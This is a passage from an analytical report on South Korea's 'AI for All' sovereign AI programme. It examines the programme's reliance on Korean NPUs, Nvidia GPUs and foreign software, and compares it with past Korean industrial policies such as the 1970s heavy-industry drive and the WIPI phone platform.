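In July, Rebellions also ran A.X K1, a Korean model with more than 500 billion parameters, on a single server using its own NPUs. The company said the server was about as efficient as one with high-end GPUs (전, 2026, *리벨리온, SKT 초거대 AI 'A.X K1' 서버 구동 성공…국산 NPU 기술력 입증*). Rebellions sells the chip and ran the demonstration itself, but the result makes running a Korean model entirely on Korean chips look feasible.

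On 9 November SK Telecom, Rebellions and Nvidia agreed to develop a system in which Nvidia's GPUs would process the user's question and Rebellions' next NPU, the Rebel R200, would generate the answer. SK Telecom will test the system in a data centre and is only considering it for AI for All, Financial News reported. The system could reduce the number of GPUs Korea needs and help Rebellions sell abroad. But it would still depend on Nvidia, whose NVLink Fusion technology would connect the chips.

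FuriosaAI belongs to Kakao's consortium, but Kakao may not run its service on FuriosaAI's chips. The best example of those chips in use comes from KT's side. 정 (2026) reports in *"다음 AI 요약, 퓨리오사AI NPU로 돌린다"…'풀스택 소버린 AI' 첫 상용화* that Daum already uses them to run Upstage's Solar model, which summarises search results. This is useful evidence for AI for All because summarising a few web pages is one of the main tasks of a chatbot with search.

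Korean chips depend on other countries too. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures FuriosaAI's current chip. Ahn notes that Korea buys its lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, from the Netherlands and many key materials from Japan. Switching from Nvidia to FuriosaAI would protect Korea against an American company's decision, but not against every supply disruption.

#### The chip quota the government dropped

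The government originally required the National AI Computing Center, a planned data centre with more than 15,000 GPUs, to get 50 percent of its AI chips from Korean designers by 2030. After two calls for private partners failed, the ministry dropped the quota in September 2025 and let bidders propose their own ways of supporting Korean chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. The quota was probably not the main obstacle, since companies had objected mainly to the state's majority stake and their own liability, but dropping it removed a risk for investors.

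Ten months later the same ministry set a 50 percent quota for Korean models in AI for All. Treating models and chips differently is reasonable, because several Korean models were good enough for a chatbot by then, while Korean chip companies had few large customers. But a chip quota is one way to create those customers. China has taken a harder line and reportedly wants one domestic chip installed for every Western chip it imports, Ahn writes.

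AI for All could later move to the national computing centre, which has no minimum share of Korean chips. When the ministry dropped that quota, it also promised to steer work from public projects, including AI for All, to the centre.

The government is buying some NPUs for its own staff. In September a public agency began looking for a contractor to run civil servants' AI on at least 25 Korean servers, 18 with FuriosaAI chips and seven with Rebellions chips. The servers should cost about 10 billion won, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*. That is about 6 percent of what the ministry plans to spend on leasing B200s for AI for All in 2027. The agency will compare the NPUs with GPUs on performance, reliability and cost, and the results would help the operators decide whether to rent NPUs.

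Chip companies want much larger orders. At a National Assembly forum in September, Rebellions' chief executive, Park Sung-hyun, asked public buyers to compare chips by performance instead of writing their requirements around a particular foreign GPU. This change would cost the state very little. Kim Joo-young, who runs the chip company HyperAccel, warned at the same forum that making a prototype is very different from reliably supplying 10,000 chips a month (권, 2026, *"엔비디아 독주 뚫으려면 국내서 먼저 써야"…K-팹리스, NPU 수출 지원 호소*). Korea therefore could not replace Nvidia quickly in an emergency, even if Korean NPUs were just as good.

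### Data centres and cloud software

안 reported in August that KT plans to use its own data centres, cloud and network, with software from its Korean partners Lablup and VESSL AI. Kakao's consortium includes two Korean cloud companies, Kakao Enterprise and LG CNS, according to 남 (2026), *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은*. If KT follows its plan, an American cloud company therefore could not shut down its service, and probably could not shut down Kakao's either.

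Korean models still depend on some foreign software. Nvidia's GPUs need Nvidia's own software, and most AI developers use open-source tools such as PyTorch, which Meta created. If relations broke down, Korean companies could keep using the copies they have, but they would lose Nvidia's updates and have to fix new security holes themselves.

KT's routing software, Token Factory, could help in a cut-off because KT designed it to accept new Korean models. If one model became unavailable, KT could send users' questions to another. According to 박, KT also expects the software to reduce token use by 16 to 20 percent, which would help if chips were scarce.

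### Models, applications and data

The models are the most Korean part of the technology. Some developers have borrowed published foreign designs, but nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs in Korea with parameters its Korean developer trained. The weak point is that operators may use foreign models for a few difficult functions.

The operators own the applications, and the government controls the public systems that the agents will connect to. Apple and Google still control the app stores, so they could block a new app or an update. SK Telecom's telephone service avoids this problem because callers need neither an app nor a smartphone.

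Data should mostly stay with the operators in Korea. But when an operator sends a question to a foreign company's model, the question and any personal details in it may leave the country. An operator can avoid this by running an open-weight foreign model on its own servers. On 1 December, Bae said the government wanted to treat citizens as producers of data and economic value, not just as users, 송 reported. That makes it more important to know where their conversations go.

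### Three levels of sovereign AI

Whether all this amounts to sovereign AI depends on the definition. *소버린 AI 동향 및 R&D에 대한 시사점* (김, 2024), a paper for the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), proposed three levels of sovereign AI. The levels are the researcher's own proposal, not ETRI's official position.

| Level | What a country needs | Does AI for All reach it? |
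|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | Data stays in the country under its own law. Domestic companies run models suited to its language and values, and may use foreign open-source models. | Yes, except where questions go to a foreign company's servers |
| 2. Model | Domestic companies develop and run the models themselves. | Mostly |
| 3. Technology and public sector | The state and domestic companies lead the development of AI for security and public services, including any future human-level AI. | No |

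The second level is meant for a situation where foreign developers stop sharing their open models, a danger similar to the one the ministry's independence test addresses. AI for All would fully reach this level if operators used only independent models. It cannot reach the third level by itself, because a consumer chatbot does not give Korea military AI or the lead in research.

None of the three levels requires Korean chips. 김 says elsewhere that truly independent AI also needs chips, data and electricity, but treats buying GPUs and working with Nvidia as sensible ways to get computing power. Under this scheme, AI for All can be largely sovereign while running entirely on American hardware. Ahn's definition is much stricter because it covers the whole supply chain, though it lets a country rely on friendly countries. The government can therefore truthfully call the models sovereign, but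 that doesn't mean Korea could carry on without Nvidia.

### The operators' American partners

SK Telecom calls its strategy "self-reliance and cooperation". It has invested in Anthropic and Perplexity, worked with Anthropic to develop a language model for telecoms companies, and partnered with Amazon's cloud business. In September 2025, a month after the government chose it to develop a Korean model, SK Telecom began offering its customers up to three months of ChatGPT Plus for the price of one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Plus "1+2 Months" Promotion*.

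KT has given all its staff Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. It is also building a secure cloud for public bodies and banks on Microsoft's technology, according to Microsoft's *How South Korea is building an AI-powered future for everyone*. The page does not link that cloud to AI for All. If KT moved its public-service agent to that cloud, the move would add a foreign dependence that its August plan avoids.

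Kakao put ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk in October 2025 under a partnership with OpenAI. LG Electronics, Kakao's consortium partner, built a home robot with OpenAI's models, which it gets through Microsoft.

These ties do not give American companies control of AI for All. They help the operators learn how leading AI products work, and SK Telecom's investments have grown greatly in value. But they give the operators mixed motives, since SK Telecom profits as an investor when Anthropic grows, and Kakao has promoted a competitor of its own chatbot. They also offer little protection, since Korea got no exemption in June even though one of its largest companies had invested in Anthropic.

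The chip partnerships Seoul announced in San Francisco give Korea more bargaining power. Samsung and SK hynix make most of the fast memory that goes into AI chips, so a ban on selling GPUs to Korea would put Nvidia's memory supply at risk. Washington would probably think much harder about such a ban than it did about blocking two new models. Korea would also suffer if it held back memory, because chips are its largest export.

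The preference for Korean models could cause friction with Washington, since it keeps OpenAI, Google and Anthropic out of most of a subsidised market. Korea has a fairly good answer, because those companies can still sell to anyone in the country and the programme spends most of its money on American chips. This answer would be weaker if the government extended the quotas to banks or other private companies.

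### Does partial dependence defeat the purpose?

Ahn's supply-chain argument is the best reason to think Korea would still depend on foreign suppliers. Ahn thinks Korea is a successful supplier of memory and electrical equipment, but that its large sales don't make it sovereign. A government that wanted to pressure Korea could target the layer of the supply chain where Korea is weakest. If Korea used its own models, that government could still apply pressure through chips.

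SK Telecom's chief executive, Jeong Jae-heon, argued for a fallback at the September kickoff, saying that daily life built on foreign AI could stop if Koreans became unable to use it properly, 김 reported. Park of Rebellions argued in November that independence in core technologies and control over data and infrastructure matter more than making everything in Korea. Both run companies that benefit from this view, and Park had just signed an agreement with Nvidia, but they are right that a country can gain a lot of protection without replacing every foreign part.

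The two arguments lead to different conclusions depending on what a foreign government blocks and for how long.

| What Korea loses | AI for All on the first day | AI for All after a year |
|---|---|---|
| American models | Most chat continues. Functions that use a foreign model fail unless a Korean one can take over. | Korean models do all the work, less well on difficult tasks |
| New Nvidia chips | Everything continues | Too few chips for agents or many new users, and new models arrive late |
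| Nvidia's software updates | Everything continues | Security and compatibility problems grow |

A cut-off of American models would also send more people to AI for All than it could serve. The ministry estimates that the 512 GPUs available this year can handle about 2.6 million people a day. ChatGPT had about 24.7 million monthly users in September. If one in five of them needed a chatbot on a given day, almost 5 million people would turn to AI for All that day. Answers would become very slow, even though every Korean model still worked.

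The government could solve this quickly if it prepared. According to 최, more than 10,000 of the GPUs the government plans to allocate in 2027 are already in use, mostly for other projects. Lending 1,000 of them to the operators would let them serve another 5 million people a day. Some researchers would have to pause their training runs for a few weeks, but that would be a small sacrifice.

The fallback argument is therefore the better one for a repeat of June. Losing American models for 19 days would inconvenience AI for All's users, but they could continue most of what they do. Ahn's argument gets stronger the longer a chip ban lasts, but such a ban is much less likely because the two allies need each other's chips.

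The ministry could test the fallback by having each operator switch off all foreign models for a day. This would show which functions fail and whether the routing software finds a Korean replacement. A second test could move one simple service entirely to NPUs. Both tests would cost little and reveal more about Korea's independence than the share of Korean models used in an ordinary month.

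## Has guaranteed demand built lasting technology companies before?

State support has helped build lasting Korean companies before, but mostly through cheap credit rather than guaranteed demand at home. The best studies of the 1970s find that companies the government helped to get loans were still growing faster decades later. In the 2000s, Korea did guarantee demand for a home-grown technology by requiring phones with internet access to carry a software platform called WIPI, but it dropped the rule after four years. AI for All puts more pressure on its operators than WIPI put on anyone, but it gives model developers less direct help than steelmakers and shipbuilders got.

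### The infant-industry argument

Haggard compared President Lee's bet on AI with earlier presidents' bets on shipbuilding, chips and cars. The usual economic case for such bets is the infant-industry argument. A new company has high costs because it lacks experience, and established foreign competitors can undersell it before it has time to learn. If the state keeps the company going for a few years, its costs fall as it produces more, until it can compete without help.

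A company that expects to recover its early losses as it learns could borrow to cover them, so learning alone does not justify government support. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, gives two reasons why a company might not borrow. What it learns may spread to other companies, so it would get only part of the benefit. Or lenders may refuse to finance the difficult early years. Both reasons are plausible for Korean AI, since engineers change jobs and a model costs a lot to train before it earns anything.

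Support must also be temporary, the companies must actually learn while they receive it, and something must force them to improve during that time. Otherwise the state may pay indefinitely for companies that never catch up.

Catching up is harder when foreign competitors are improving too. Suppose a Korean company's costs are 120 and a foreign competitor's are 100, and the Korean company's costs fall by 10 percent each time it doubles its total output. If the competitor's costs stay at 100, the Korean company catches up after two doublings, which take its costs to 108 and then 97. If the competitor cuts its costs to 80 in the meantime, the Korean company needs four doublings. This is a serious problem in AI, where the leading foreign developers improve very quickly.

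### What the drive of the 1970s achieved

In January 1973, President Park Chung-hee launched the heavy and chemical industry drive, which targeted steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The main motive was security. In 1969 President Nixon had announced that America's Asian allies could no longer count on its direct military support, and South Korea had no arms industry. The Korean argument for sovereign AI after the June cut-off is similar.

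In 1969 the World Bank helped block a Korean steel mill because it thought the country had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that Korea would do better to import steel and make other things. Supporters of Korean AI can fairly use this example against people who say Korea should leave foundation models to the Americans. But it shows only that sceptics can be wrong, and lenders are also right to reject many projects.

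Lane compared the gap between targeted and other manufacturing industries in each year from 1967 to 1986 with the gap in 1972. The drive raised the output of targeted industries by more than 100 percent relative to the others, and their labour productivity by more than 15 percent. The other industries did not shrink. Lane also compared Korea's exports with other countries' exports from the same industries, in case heavy industry was growing everywhere. The targeted Korean industries still pulled ahead after 1973.

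The second major study, Choi and Levchenko's *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (2021), follows individual companies for much longer. It uses records from the national archives to identify which companies received foreign loans that the government had approved and guaranteed. Because the government had concentrated its support in the southeast, the study measures how much better heavy industry did than other industries there, and compares this with the same difference elsewhere in the country.

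From 1982 to 2009, sales at companies that received twice as much subsidised credit grew by 12 percentage points more in total, or about 0.4 points a year. These companies also became more productive and exported more. They did not charge higher markups in the long run, so their growth does not seem to have come from weaker competition.

Neither study proves that the drive was worth its full cost. Lane did not try to measure the cost or the effect on the whole economy. Choi and Levchenko now estimate that Koreans' welfare would have been 3 to 4 percent lower without the drive. Their estimate was 7 to 12 percent in 2023, and 22 to 31 percent in the version summarised in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021). The evidence on sales is much firmer than these welfare estimates, which depend heavily on how the economists model learning.

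The NBER summary also covers a less favourable study of individual factories by Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin. They too found faster growth, but much of the money went to factories that used it badly, possibly because the large family-owned conglomerates received most of the support. Without this waste, productivity in the targeted industries and regions would have been about 40 percent higher in 1980.

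### Cheap credit, exports and home demand

Credit was the main tool of the drive. According to Lane, subsidised "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit, and their interest rates averaged five percentage points less than those on ordinary loans. The foreign loans were even cheaper. Choi and Levchenko found that companies paid about 1 percent interest on them after inflation. Unofficial lenders in Korea charged 30 to 40 percent while inflation averaged 14.5 percent.

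Exports tested the companies because the government could not guarantee them foreign customers. A foreign shipping line had no reason to buy a bad ship just because it was Korean. Park wanted annual exports to reach 10 billion dollars by the early 1980s, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy*. Lane's estimates cover all the policies together, so they do not show how much the export target added to the effect of cheap credit.

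Guaranteed sales at home seem to have mattered much less. On average, the targeted industries had less protection from imports than other industries did, and the government let many of the targeted companies import materials at very low duties. Lane therefore considers the case for home-market protection weak. The average does not rule out heavy protection for a particular product, such as cars.

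Lane also tested whether supported companies pass demand on to their suppliers, as when a bigger shipbuilder buys more steel. This is close to the mechanism of AI for All. Lane found no clear benefit for industries that sold to the targeted ones. That is only weak evidence against the mechanism, because the planners had mostly chosen industries that make basic materials and parts, which have few suppliers of their own.

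Choi and Levchenko found some evidence in 2023 that suppliers gained, but the summary of their paper's current version no longer mentions it. In the 2023 version, learning inside the subsidised companies raised welfare by only 3 to 4 percent, and learning by their suppliers explained the rest of the gain. The total gain in the current version is also 3 to 4 percent, so they have probably removed the suppliers' gains.

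The clearer benefits went to the customers of the targeted industries. Customer industries that used more of the targeted products grew faster and later exported more. In AI, the equivalent customers would be start-ups that build good agents on cheap Korean models. They may gain more from AI for All than the model developers do.

The 1970s drive is therefore a better precedent for the Independent AI Foundation Model project than for a quota on chatbot use. The project gives developers expensive equipment they might not be able to finance themselves.

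### WIPI, the platform every phone had to carry

WIPI, the Wireless Internet Platform for Interoperability, was software that let a phone run downloaded games and other programs. Before WIPI, according to the technology blog Web 2.0 Asia, SK Telecom used its own platform, KTF used BREW from the American company Qualcomm, and LG Telecom used Java. A developer had to build each game at least three times to reach customers of all three carriers. The government began a project for a common standard in 2001 and made WIPI compulsory in April 2005.

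A common standard was a sensible answer to that problem, but the government also had an industrial aim. The Korea Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, later said the requirement was meant to "protect and foster the domestic software industry", according to a press report reprinted in *South Korea - opening the market for handsets* (2008).

The American government objected before the rule took effect, because the original plan would have shut out BREW, which had more than seven million Korean subscribers. In April 2004 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced a compromise that let competing American systems stay on the market. Techdirt's *Bye Bye Brew In South Korea, Say Hello To WIPI* (2005) reported that phones still had to carry WIPI and that most manufacturers saw little point in offering BREW as well. Qualcomm adapted by making WIPI run on top of BREW,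 and Qualcomm (2007) announced that KTF was selling such phones.

By December 2008, about 86 percent of the phones in use in Korea had WIPI, according to a Korea Times report reprinted in *Door Opens for Apple iPhone in Korea* (2008). The government had created almost as much demand for the platform as it could.

#### Who gained

The same page quotes the lawyer Brendon Carr, who thought WIPI had done little for mobile services but had protected Samsung and LG very well. The total cost of adding WIPI was about the same however many phones a company sold, and no other country used it. If the work cost 1 billion won, that would be 200 won per phone for a company that sold 5 million phones and 20,000 won per phone for a newcomer that sold 50,000.

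Carr was right about the costs, but WIPI only helped Samsung and LG keep a lead they had already won over Motorola. Samsung had more than half of the home market by July 1995, ten years before the requirement, according to Dae-Won Kim's 2010 master's thesis at the KDI School in Seoul, *The study on the Smartphone strategies of Samsung and LG*.

The mobile carriers also did well. SK Telecom earned more than $1 billion in 2009 from Nate, its portal for music, games and other programs, according to *Can a platform, once lost, regain its power?*, a student case study on the website of Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. That figure includes data charges.

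The software developers WIPI was supposed to help gained much less. They could reach customers only through the carriers, which had more say in how profits were divided. High data charges also kept most people from using the mobile internet, and Dae-Won Kim found that data was a much smaller share of carriers' revenue in Korea than in the United States, China or Japan. In September 2009, four years after WIPI became compulsory, Lee Chan-jin, a pioneer of Korean software, said that the country's phone software industry "was sick", according to iClarified's *South Korea Approves Apple iPhone for Sale* (2009).

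#### Why it ended and what happened next

The regulator voted on 10 December 2008 to make WIPI optional from April 2009. It argued that phones worldwide were moving to general-purpose operating systems and that carriers should be free to choose. Apple had released the first iPhone in 2007, two years after the requirement took effect.

Other barriers besides WIPI kept the iPhone out. International Business Times reported that the regulator had to lift another restriction in September 2009. Dae-Won Kim also blames the carriers, which did not want to lose their profitable data business. When the iPhone arrived in November 2009, smartphones' share of the Korean phone market rose from 3 to 10 percent in a week.

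Samsung and LG had to catch up quickly, and neither relied on WIPI to do it. Samsung released the Galaxy S, which ran Google's Android, in 2010 and is still one of the world's largest phone makers. LG was slower and left the business in 2021. Dae-Won Kim mainly blames the companies' strategies of guarding their existing profits and waiting for others to create new markets. This explanation is convincing because the same rule had protected both companies and only one recovered, though protection also made waiting seem safer than it was.

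### Home demand and foreign buyers

Korea had done much better with CDMA, a digital system for mobile calls. Qualcomm had developed the basic technology, and in 1993 the Korean government led Samsung, LG and Hyundai in a project to turn it into a commercial network. Samsung learned in its home market to make a product that foreign carriers already wanted. Dae-Won Kim writes that the service opened in Korea in 1996 and that Samsung signed a contract the same year to supply CDMA phones to the American carrier Sprint.

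WiBro, a Korean wireless internet system, had too few customers even at home. It became an international standard in 2005, but KT and SK Telecom attracted only 500,000 subscribers in five years, according to Lim's *WIPI, WiBro, DMB... Galapagos Technologies Lagging Behind in Standards Competition*. Most of the world chose a competing system, LTE, and the government gave up on WiBro in 2013.

Home demand therefore seems to help most when companies use it to learn skills they can sell elsewhere. Software has generally been a difficult field for this kind of policy. *A socio-technical analysis of software policy in Korea* calls the results of the country's efforts to promote software "not remarkable".

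### How AI for All compares

| Condition | Heavy industry drive | WIPI | AI for All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies learn from production | Probably | Little sign of it | Operators should, outside developers may not |
| Support removes the main obstacle | Yes, through cheap credit | No | Partly, as GPUs go to the operators |
| Companies must perform | Yes, to win exports | Hardly, as phones had to carry it | Yes for operators, less so for developers |
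| Foreign buyers want the product | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Support ends | 1979, after Park's assassination | 2009, by the regulator's decision | 31 December 2030, by plan |

Using factory records from after the Korean heavy-industry drive ended, Lane found that a factory's costs fell as it gained experience, and that its own experience generally mattered more than its industry's. If AI is similar, the operators will learn more than the developers whose models they run.

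What companies learn may also lose its value faster than it did in the 1970s. A steel mill can stay in use for decades, but a model from 2026 will probably be outdated by 2028. Trained engineers and loyal customers will last longer, so the developers most need to gain those from the programme.

The programme's biggest improvement on WIPI is that its operators are under real pressure to attract users. A Korean who bought a phone in 2006 could hardly avoid WIPI, but anyone who dislikes the new chatbots can go back to ChatGPT in a minute. The three operators also compete with one another, and the ministry may replace one that attracts very few users.

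However, the three carriers that controlled the phone market in the 2000s are all taking part: SK Telecom, KT (which absorbed KTF) and LG Uplus (the successor to LG Telecom). As in the WIPI years, small software developers will depend on much larger companies to reach customers. Competition from free foreign chatbots should at least stop the operators from becoming as comfortable as the carriers were.

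The outside developers face weaker competition. KT can replace Upstage's model with LG's, but it cannot use OpenAI's to meet the 30 percent rule, so the developers have to beat one another rather than the world's best models. An equivalent of Park's export target would be a target for revenue from customers who are free to choose foreign models. Meeting it would show that a developer could survive without the quota.

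The quotas are at least more flexible than WIPI, a particular technology that the government required phones to carry even after the rest of the world had moved to other technologies. AI for All specifies who must develop the models but not how they must work, so Korean developers can adopt better designs as they appear. The risk is that their models will still fall behind in quality.

A fixed end date is another advantage, because the operators know from the start that they will need other income. But neither precedent shows that a Korean government will end support on schedule. The heavy industry drive ended because an assassin killed the president who championed it, and the regulator dropped WIPI once it was an obvious obstacle.

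The programme may also turn out better than it looks in 2030. In Lane's study, the targeted industries' export advantage kept growing after support ended in 1979. If the developers have few foreign customers in 2030, that would not prove AI for All had failed, although in such a fast-moving industry they should have some by then.

President Lee's term ends in June 2030, so the next president will have to decide whether to let the support lapse that December. Ending a popular free chatbot could upset millions of voters, while the loss of cheap loans mainly upset steelmakers. The government is therefore most likely to end the support on schedule if few people are using the services.
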